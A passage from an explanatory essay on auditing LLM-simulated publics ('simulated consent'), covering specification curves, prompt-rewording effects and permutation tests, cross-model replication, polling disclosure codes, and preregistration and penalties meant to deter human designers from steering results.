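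To avoid both, Linde and colleagues follow a distinction drawn by Del Giudice and Gangestad. Options that measure the same thing equally well belong on one curve. Where one option is better, or the options measure different things, the analyst should draw separate curves or drop the worse option. The statistics blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026) similarly holds that the analyst should find all the paths equally plausible before seeing any results. It allows more variety when the aim is only to show how loosely researchers have defined their question. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) offers guidance on judging whether options are defensible and equivalent.

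By this standard, the twelve versions of the road charge shouldn't be counted together, because leaving out rural residents changes whose consent the authority is measuring. Three of the six versions that include rural residents pass, as do all six that leave them out. The reported 56.25 per cent is 3 points above the highest result that includes them. Weighting by trips rather than residents arguably changes the measure too, and one of the three versions that include everybody and weight by residents passes. Depending on which versions the auditor counts, the same simulated answers could produce a reported pass rate of 33, 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

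Even specialists find some choices hard to classify. When Linde and colleagues re-analysed a study of politicians' personality traits in 960 ways, they weren't sure whether to treat the language models and older text-analysis programs as equivalent. The original researchers had picked the one with the best accuracy score. Linde and colleagues decided to treat them all as equivalent, partly because a good overall score doesn't show whether a program makes more mistakes about one party than another. They concede that others could object, and recommend that independent experts review the list of analyses before anyone runs them.

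They also warn against hiding configurations that fail. Teuken, one of the models in that re-analysis, failed to classify more than half of the texts, and its failures were uneven across parties. A simulated constituency could have the same problem if a model refused to play some groups more often than others. An auditor who silently dropped the unusable answers would change the mix of people as well as the sample size.

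The auditor has the advantage of hindsight, and Linde and colleagues ask analysts to allow for it. A designer may have changed a setting because the first one crashed. Linde and colleagues would rather use the curve to find the conditions under which a result holds than to declare the result invalid.

### Rewordings that move everyone at once

An auditor can examine the designers' choice of wording more closely by writing many versions of the question with the same meaning. The auditor should analyse the answers carefully, because a rewording tends to shift many personas' answers in the same direction.

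Hayden Helm and Carey Priebe give a statistical model of this in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. It concerns surveys in which personas react to two messages, A and B. Let $p_i$ be the chance that persona *i* says yes before any effect of wording, and $p_{ij}$ the chance under rewording *j*. The model uses log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 at 50 per cent and rise with *p*:

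$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}^A) = \text{logit}(p_i) + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}^B) = \text{logit}(p_i) + \beta + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\beta$ is the real difference between the messages, $u_j$ is the shift that rewording *j* causes in every persona, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is its additional effect on persona *i* alone. The two shifts have a combined variance of $1/\gamma$, of which a share $\rho$ belongs to $u_j$. For *N* personas and *M* rewordings of one message, the average shift has the variance

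$$\frac{1}{\gamma M}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

More personas reduce only the second term. For a Mistral model with 14 billion parameters, Helm and Priebe estimated $\gamma$ at 0.40 and $\rho$ at 0.45. With five rewordings and 50 personas, the standard deviation of the average shift is then 0.48. Increasing the personas to 5,000 lowers it only to 0.47, while keeping 50 personas and using ten rewordings lowers it to 0.34. A single rewording one standard deviation more favourable than average would raise a persona's chance of saying yes from 50 to 74 per cent, or to 60 per cent with Mistral Large, which is bigger and less sensitive to rewording.

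The printed equations give both messages the same $u_j$, which would cancel when a researcher subtracts one from the other. In practice, the messages use different sentences, each with its own shift, so the shifts don't cancel.

In the paper's main demonstration, Helm and Priebe had a model write 50 ways of saying that a customer wants to buy sneakers, and asked simulated shoppers whether they would be interested in the product too. They split the sentences into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half to the other. Both halves described the same product, so every significant difference was a false alarm. A valid test would produce a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Two standard tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, produced one more than 80 per cent of the time in some settings.

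The sign test counts how many personas lean each way and treats each one as separate evidence. With 10 personas, its false-alarm rate was at most 32 per cent for all ten models. With 50, it was between 31 and 72 per cent for nine of them (the tenth said yes to everything). The larger panel made the test more likely to report a difference that came from the sentences. The 50 sentences differ slightly in meaning, since some mention running shoes or "athletic footwear", but that should not favour either half when the split is random.

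### Flipping the signs

The remedy in the paper is a permutation test, which treats each rewording, and not each persona, as one piece of evidence. Suppose the authority claims that its personas prefer spending the road-charge money on buses to spending it on road repairs. An auditor could test the claim like this:

1. Write six rewordings of each proposal, pair them up, and put all of them to the 1,000 personas.
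2. For each pair, subtract approval of the repairs from approval of the buses. Say the differences are 6, 4, 5, −1, 3 and 1 points.
3. Take the average, which is 3 points.
4. List every way of giving the six differences a plus or minus sign. There are 2⁶, or 64.
5. Count how many of the 64 have an average at least as far from zero as 3 points. Here six do, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.094.

If the use of the money made no difference, each pair would be as likely to favour repairs as buses, and all 64 patterns would be equally likely. A p-value of 0.094 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A test that treated all 12,000 answers as independent would have given about 0.001.

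If the fourth pair had favoured buses by 1 point, all six differences would have been positive. Only that pattern and its mirror image would then reach the observed average, for a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. No set of six differences can give a lower one. With *M* rewordings, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

$$\frac{2}{2^M} = 2^{1-M}$$

With five rewordings, the smallest p-value an exact two-sided test can give is 0.0625, however large the difference or the panel. An auditor therefore needs at least six rewordings to reach the 5 per cent threshold.

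One of Helm and Priebe's theorems says that, for any fixed number of rewordings, the test will almost certainly detect any real difference if there are enough personas. At the 5 per cent level, that can't be true for five or fewer rewordings. Yet Helm and Priebe report that the test distinguished sneakers from boots up to 67 per cent of the time with five. Their algorithm draws sign patterns at random instead of listing all 32, so an estimated p-value can fall below 0.05 by luck even when the exact one would not, which may partly explain the result. With six or more rewordings, the theorem holds if both messages share the same shifts. If each message has its own shifts, adding personas only makes the measurements of the same few differences more precise.

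The practical advice still holds despite this problem. For the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model with 50 personas, the detection rate was 49 per cent with five rewordings and 100 per cent with twenty. In the sneaker demonstration with 50 personas, the permutation test's false-alarm rate was 2 to 8 per cent for the nine usable models.

An auditor can adapt the test to a single approval rate by using its distance from the pass mark, assuming rewordings push approval up and down symmetrically. If six versions of the road-charge question gave 52, 49, 54, 51, 47 and 53 per cent, the average would be 51, just above a pass mark of 50. Testing the differences from 50 gives a p-value of 30/64, or 0.47, so the simulation gives hardly any reason to think approval is above the mark.

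### Running the same people on another model

The auditor can also keep the design and replace the model. In the comparison of sneakers and boots, the result was a preference for sneakers with Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model and for boots with Qwen's model of the same size. The strength of the preference also varied within each family, but it didn't increase steadily with model size. Helm and Priebe recommend repeating any such survey on several models before acting on it.

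Larger models can also produce different results. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) compares simulated users on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The simulated users on all three models favoured revisions that covered both payment and liability over revisions to liability alone, but in a task about a breakfast stop, the effect depended on the model. Some other parts of the set-up also differed between the three, so the model may not be the only cause.

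In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) let agents on different models post and comment in simulated social networks, and rotated which model played which persona. With four models in the network, an agent's model explained 31.7 per cent of the variation in comments per post, and its persona explained 5.6 per cent. Comments per post measure attention rather than opinion, but the result suggests a risk for a constituency that mixes models. If the designer assigned urban residents to one model and rural residents to another, some of the difference between the two groups would come from the models.

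In the same experiment, Roytburg and Ippolito used only features of the wording to identify, with 92 per cent accuracy, which of five models had written a text. An auditor might use a similar method to discover that a published transcript came from a different model than the one the designer named. The method would probably be worse at detecting a retrained version of the named model.

When models disagree, the auditor can't assume the most capable one is right. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the link between people's groups and their opinions more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. Models can also agree and be wrong. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports flattening in all eight models tested, and adding personas didn't reduce it. In the Korean reactor simulation, the debates on all six models ended on the opposite side from the real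 panel.

### When the original model is gone

All of these audits work only if the auditor can run the designer's model. Companies that offer models over the internet can update or withdraw them at any time. Linde and colleagues left GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both used in the original study, out of their re-analysis because they consider such hosted models impossible to reproduce. If an auditor gets 49 per cent where the authority reported 56, the authority can reply that the model has changed since, and the auditor may have no way to check. A designer can prevent this dispute by using a model whose files anyone can download and keep, but such a model may simulate the residents less well.

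An audit, like a survey, can copy the designer's list of groups. If the audit also leaves out rural residents, every remaining version in the table passes and the verdict looks robust. To discover that the verdict depends on the missing group, the auditor has to write personas for people the designer never included and defend the decision to add them.

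## What rules would deter a designer from steering?

An auditor can rerun a simulation only if the designer discloses that it is one and shares the details. In March 2026 the American news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. The figures came from Aaru, a company that simulates survey respondents with language models, but Axios did not mention at first that the respondents were simulated. According to Futurism's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, an editor's note later said that Axios had updated the article "to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm".

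Heartland Forward, an organisation that works on maternal health policy, had commissioned the study. Its summary, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), reported that 78.8 per cent of "Americans" supported more federal funding to reduce maternal deaths. It mentioned that Aaru simulates individuals, but called the study a poll and claimed that the method was not subject to bias. It didn't give the model's name, the prompts, the weights or the exact number of personas. In a press release, the president of Heartland Forward concluded that "the public is ready for action". In this case of simulated consent, an advocate for a policy presented simulated approval as the public's own.

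Around the same time, Nate Silver's website, Silver Bulletin, reported that a pollster called the Public Sentiment Institute had added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 real respondents. If each agent counted as much as a person, the agents made up 23 per cent of the sample. If approval of the road charge were 10 points higher among the agents than among the people in a sample like this, adding the agents would raise overall approval by 2.3 points, enough to pass the charge. It would also appear to reduce the margin of error from 5.1 points to 4.4, although the pollster had interviewed no more people.

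These cases show poor disclosure but don't prove steering. There is no evidence that Aaru or the Public Sentiment Institute tried several configurations and kept the one they liked. But Heartland Forward published so little about Aaru's method that an outsider couldn't have ruled it out.

### What the professional codes require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) was already revising its rules when the Axios article appeared. Its *Proposed Revision of Code of Professional Ethics Summary* (2026) is dated 23 March, and AAPOR's members amended the code in June. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to identify any AI-generated cases and forbids them to describe such data as a "poll" or "survey". If a sample mixes people and AI, they must say so and give the number of human responses. They must also disclose the sponsor, how they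 generated the answers, the exact question wording, any context likely to influence the answers, and the weighting method.

With these details, a reader of the road-charge result would know that the question mentioned the buses, but not how many other questions the designer had tried, because the code doesn't require researchers to report discarded runs. Ana, Ben and Carla, who published the same configuration after very different searches, could therefore make identical disclosures. The code does forbid researchers to "knowingly select" methods that yield misleading conclusions. Carla probably broke that rule, but her disclosure wouldn't prove it. Ben didn't break it, because he never realised he was selecting.

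The international code for market and opinion research (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025) addresses the problem more directly. It makes researchers and their clients jointly responsible for ensuring that published results involve "no undue selectivity of the findings". They must also tell the public if synthetic data played a significant role. However, it isn't clear whether an unpublished trial run counts as a finding. Researchers have to declare conflicts of interest only to the client, who may be the one with an interest in the outcome. The code also gives clients, but not critics, the right to ask for an independent check of data collection.

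Both codes could require designers to list every configuration they ran and its result. This would be an easy improvement and would help honest designers like Ben notice what they were doing. But it relies on self-reporting, which Thomas and colleagues regard as the main weakness of research checklists. Carla could run her search from another account and leave it off the list.

Some organisations refuse to use simulated answers at all. The polling aggregator FiftyPlusOne excludes fully simulated polls and those that mix people with AI. In *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), it argues that a poll should ask people what they think, and that simulations are likely to share errors, so averaging won't cancel those errors as it does with independent polls. The Pew Research Center interviews only real people for its polls. When it tested simulated respondents in *How well synthetic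 samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the results were 12 points off on average.

Excluding a simulation from polling averages works without proof that its designer steered the result, and it takes away the publicity a sponsor wants. It has little effect on a regional authority that uses a simulation to make its own decision, since the authority doesn't need the result to appear in those averages.

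### Why ordinary preregistration fails

In a preregistered study, researchers publish their full procedure before collecting any data. If they survey residents about the road charge, they commit to one wording before they can know which would produce the most approval.

The designer of a simulation can learn the result before registering a plan. Carla can run 20 configurations in private on Monday, preregister the one with 56 per cent approval on Tuesday, and run it again in public on Wednesday. She has followed the registered plan exactly, and readers will probably trust her result more than if she hadn't preregistered. Thomas and colleagues point out that a released model is always available for such rehearsals, whereas the data in a conventional study don't exist yet when the researcher commits to a plan.

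Their solution is to commit to a configuration before the model exists. For the road charge, it would work like this:

1. The authority experiments on current models for as long as it likes and settles on one configuration.
2. It files that configuration in a public registry with a date. The record includes the full prompts, the settings, the number of personas and the formula that turns answers into a verdict.
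3. The record also defines which future models are eligible, for example by naming model families and setting a maximum price and a minimum test score. An outsider has to be able to tell whether a new release qualifies.
4. The authority states in advance how it will treat unusable answers, and how many of them would disqualify a model and move the test to the next one.
5. When the first eligible model comes out, the authority runs the configuration unchanged and reports the result.

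The authority can still search, but only on models that won't decide the outcome.

### How often steering failed on the next model

Thomas and colleagues tested this with 11 configurations and 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their tasks involved labelling text, not simulating consent. In one task, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or an AI system. The researchers treated all the reviews as human because they predate public chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. They should have chosen the later day about half the time.

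Some configurations gave the model neutral instructions, while others nudged it, for instance by presenting polished writing as a possible sign of AI. The researchers counted steering as successful if a configuration produced a figure at least 3 percentage points above the true one. They then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

| Test | Successes on one model | Failed on the next model | Share blocked, per cent |
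|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9 |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7 |
| Forward test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7 |

The team followed its own protocol for the forward test. It registered the procedure on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Seven cases are too few to show that the protocol works better in advance than in hindsight, but the result is consistent with the other two.

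The researchers also considered a designer who chooses strategically, registering either the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had succeeded most often so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60 per cent of these attempts, and at least half when they considered each company's models separately, though some of those groups were very small.

Even a designer who never searched would usually fail, so a block rate of about 73 per cent does not by itself show how much the protocol reduced steering. Across all the usable combinations of model and configuration in the study, 12 per cent gave a false result on the peer reviews and 24 per cent on the food diaries. Configurations that had already worked on one model worked on the next 26 per cent of the time for the peer reviews and 27 per cent for the food diaries. The protocol therefore removed nearly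 all the advantage of searching on the food diaries, but on the peer reviews a designer who had searched was still about twice as likely to succeed as one who chose blindly.

Chance may account for many of the successes on the food diaries. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31 per cent of the time, and only two of the 44 successes reached the 59 per cent that a conventional significance test would require. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold of 53 per cent to catch small shifts. But there is no reason to expect a chance shift to recur on another model, so the protocol may be less effective against a wording with a real and consistent effect.

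### What the next model would not undo

Simulated consent leaves room for such consistent effects. Let $r$ be the correlation, across configurations, between approval on the current model and approval on the next one. Suppose that on both models the results for the road charge have the same average, 48.6, and the same standard deviation of 4 points. A designer who picks the best of 20 configurations on the current model can then expect this on the next:

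$$E[A_{\text{next}}] \approx 48.6 + r \times 1.87 \times 4$$

If $r$ is 0, the expected result is 48.6 and the charge has a 36 per cent chance of passing, as it would with a blind choice. If $r$ is 0.5, the expected result is 52.3 and the chance is about 74 per cent. The protocol would then halve the designer's expected gain in points, but the charge would still be likely to pass.

Nobody has measured $r$ for simulated consent, and the evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. Li and colleagues found that personas with more model-written detail moved to the left on all six models tested, so a designer who wanted a left-leaning public could probably get one from the next model too. But Jang and colleagues' full Korean personas chose renewables far less often on GPT-6-sol than on five other models, so a designer who had tuned those personas to GPT-6-sol would have got very different answers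 from the other five.

A designer could still get around the protocol by secretly registering twenty configurations, running them all on the new model and revealing only the best. Thomas and colleagues reply that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and that another, OSF, eventually makes every registration public. Waiting for a new model without registering anything would not prevent steering, because four of the six models released after the team's registration could still be steered with at least one of the 11 configurations.

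AI developers have a loophole that the paper doesn't discuss. A company can run any configuration on its own next model before releasing it. In plans like Leike's, where the developer also designs the simulated public, the eligible models would therefore have to come from other companies that hadn't given the developer early access.

In the study, someone who registered on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days (median 10.3) for the next eligible model. An authority can easily wait that long before it introduces a road charge, but a chatbot user who disputes a reply and expects a simulated verdict within minutes can't. The developer could register a standard procedure for all such disputes, but somebody would still have to word each new question and write its briefing.

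### Lotteries, opponents and independent designers

The remaining rules are proposals without comparable tests behind them.

A lottery would give the designer the same uncertainty as an unreleased model, without the wait. The authority would publish a list of configurations, give critics time to object, and then pick one to run by public random draw. Searching in private for the most favorable configuration would no longer help, because the designer couldn't choose it. The designer would have to bias the whole list, which is easier for critics to see.

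In the specification curve for the road charge, three of the six versions that include rural residents pass, so a draw from those six would give the charge a 50 per cent chance of passing. The verdict would be honest but arbitrary. If the runs need little computation, the authority would do better to run all six and take the average, which is 49.4 per cent. The lottery is more useful when each run needs a lot of computation, as a long simulated deliberation might. Both methods depend on which versions are on the list. If the authority adds the six versions without rural residents, the chance of passing in a draw rises to 75 per cent and the average to 51.5 per cent.

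Another option is to let opposed parties each submit a design. Suppose the authority and a drivers' association each choose from the twelve versions. The authority picks the one with 56.8 per cent approval and the association the one with 45.6, and the public learns that the verdict depends on who designed the simulation. If even the association's version had passed, that would have been much stronger evidence of simulated approval than any version chosen by the authority alone.

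The parties need a rule for what happens when they disagree. Taking the midpoint would reward whoever tries more configurations. With the assumed spread of 4 points, a rich authority that reports the best of 1,000 configurations would average 61.6 per cent, and a poor association that reports the worst of 20 would average 41.1. The midpoint is 51.4, so the authority would win. A better rule would treat disagreement as a failure to establish consent and put the question to real residents. Alternatively, a neutral judge could pick one of the two designs before anyone runs them, which would give each side a reason to submit a design that looks fair.

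This arrangement protects only the groups that have someone to represent them. A drivers' association has staff and money, but rural bus passengers may have neither, and future residents can't submit anything.

The third proposal is to separate the people who design the simulation from those who benefit from the verdict. Heartland Forward wanted action on maternal health and chose the firm that simulated the public's views on it. An AI developer that simulated a public to approve its own content policy would have a stronger conflict of interest, since it would also choose the configuration. An independent body could choose the designer, pay the same fee regardless of the verdict, and withhold all results from the client until the configuration was final.

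A commercial designer who hopes for more work might still guess what the client wants. Independence wouldn't help Ben either, who had no stake in the charge but stopped correcting his simulation once the result looked sensible. He needs to work without seeing the verdict. He could correct his briefing and prompts using a different proposal, such as a library closure, and put the road charge to the personas only when he had finished. Some mistakes would appear only in answers about the road charge, so he would have to leave those uncorrected or report both the original and corrected versions.

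### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that steering gives a designer a gain $G$. An auditor catches it with probability $q$, in which case the designer forfeits the gain and pays a penalty $F$. Steering pays on average unless

$$(1-q)\,G - qF < 0, \quad \text{or} \quad F > \frac{1-q}{q}\,G$$

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 |
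| 25 per cent | 3 |
| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 5 per cent | 19 |
| 1 per cent | 99 |

At a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed three times the gain. If nobody can take the gain back, for instance because the authority has already installed the toll cameras, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught ($G/q$), which is four times the gain. The calculation assumes a designer who weighs up average gains and losses. The penalty won't deter a designer who expects never to be caught or doesn't realise that the result has been steered.

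The condition also assumes that steering always succeeds and that the designer would otherwise get nothing. But an honest designer of the road-charge simulation passes 36 per cent of the time by luck. If an honest try passes with probability $p_0$ and a steered one with probability $p_1$, and auditors never accuse an honest designer, the penalty has to satisfy

$$F > \frac{(1-q)\,p_1 - p_0}{q}\,G$$

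With 20 configurations to choose from, $p_1$ is almost 1, and at $q = 0.25$ the penalty has to exceed about 1.5 times the gain from an approved charge. If the designer had to commit before the next model came out, and $r$ were 0.5, $p_1$ would be about 0.74 and the required penalty would fall to about 0.8 times the gain. If nothing carried over to the next model, searching would be pointless and no penalty would be needed. Rules that reduce the benefit of searching can therefore partly replace severe penalties.

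They also make violations easier to prove. Penalising designers just for unusually favourable results would punish many honest ones, but anyone can compare a published prompt with the registered one, or check which model came out first. A designer who breaks such a commitment can't defend the choice as reasonable. Random spot checks with real people would raise $q$ further.

Existing professional penalties are probably too small to deter steering. AAPOR can investigate a complaint about a member's work, and ESOMAR can discipline researchers who break its code, even if they correct the breach afterwards. A publicly embarrassed research firm may also lose some clients. But a developer whose simulated public has approved a profitable product, or an authority that expects years of toll revenue, could gain far more from steering than it would lose through these penalties. A court or regulator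 could impose heavier penalties, but only if the designer had broken a legal duty.

### Why procedure cannot choose the groups

Suppose the authority decides that rural residents should have no say in the road charge because few of them drive into the city. It hires an independent designer, publishes its reasons, discloses every run and draws the final configuration by lot. All six versions without rural residents pass, so the draw can't produce a refusal. If the authority waits for a new model and the other groups answer as before, the charge passes again.

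Preregistration would at least stop the authority from removing the rural group after seeing its answers. But the authority doesn't need a simulation to guess that people with long drives and few buses will dislike a road charge. It could leave them out from the start without violating its preregistration.

Letting opponents submit their own designs offers more protection, because a rural association could submit a version that includes its members. But somebody would first have to decide that the association was entitled to submit one, and putting that decision to a vote would raise the question of who could vote. Rules can require the authority to name the person who chose the groups, publish the reasons for the choice before any run, and hear objections from those it left out. Whether those reasons are good enough depends on what the authority owes people who seldom use its roads, and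 the designer could follow every rule and still get that wrong.
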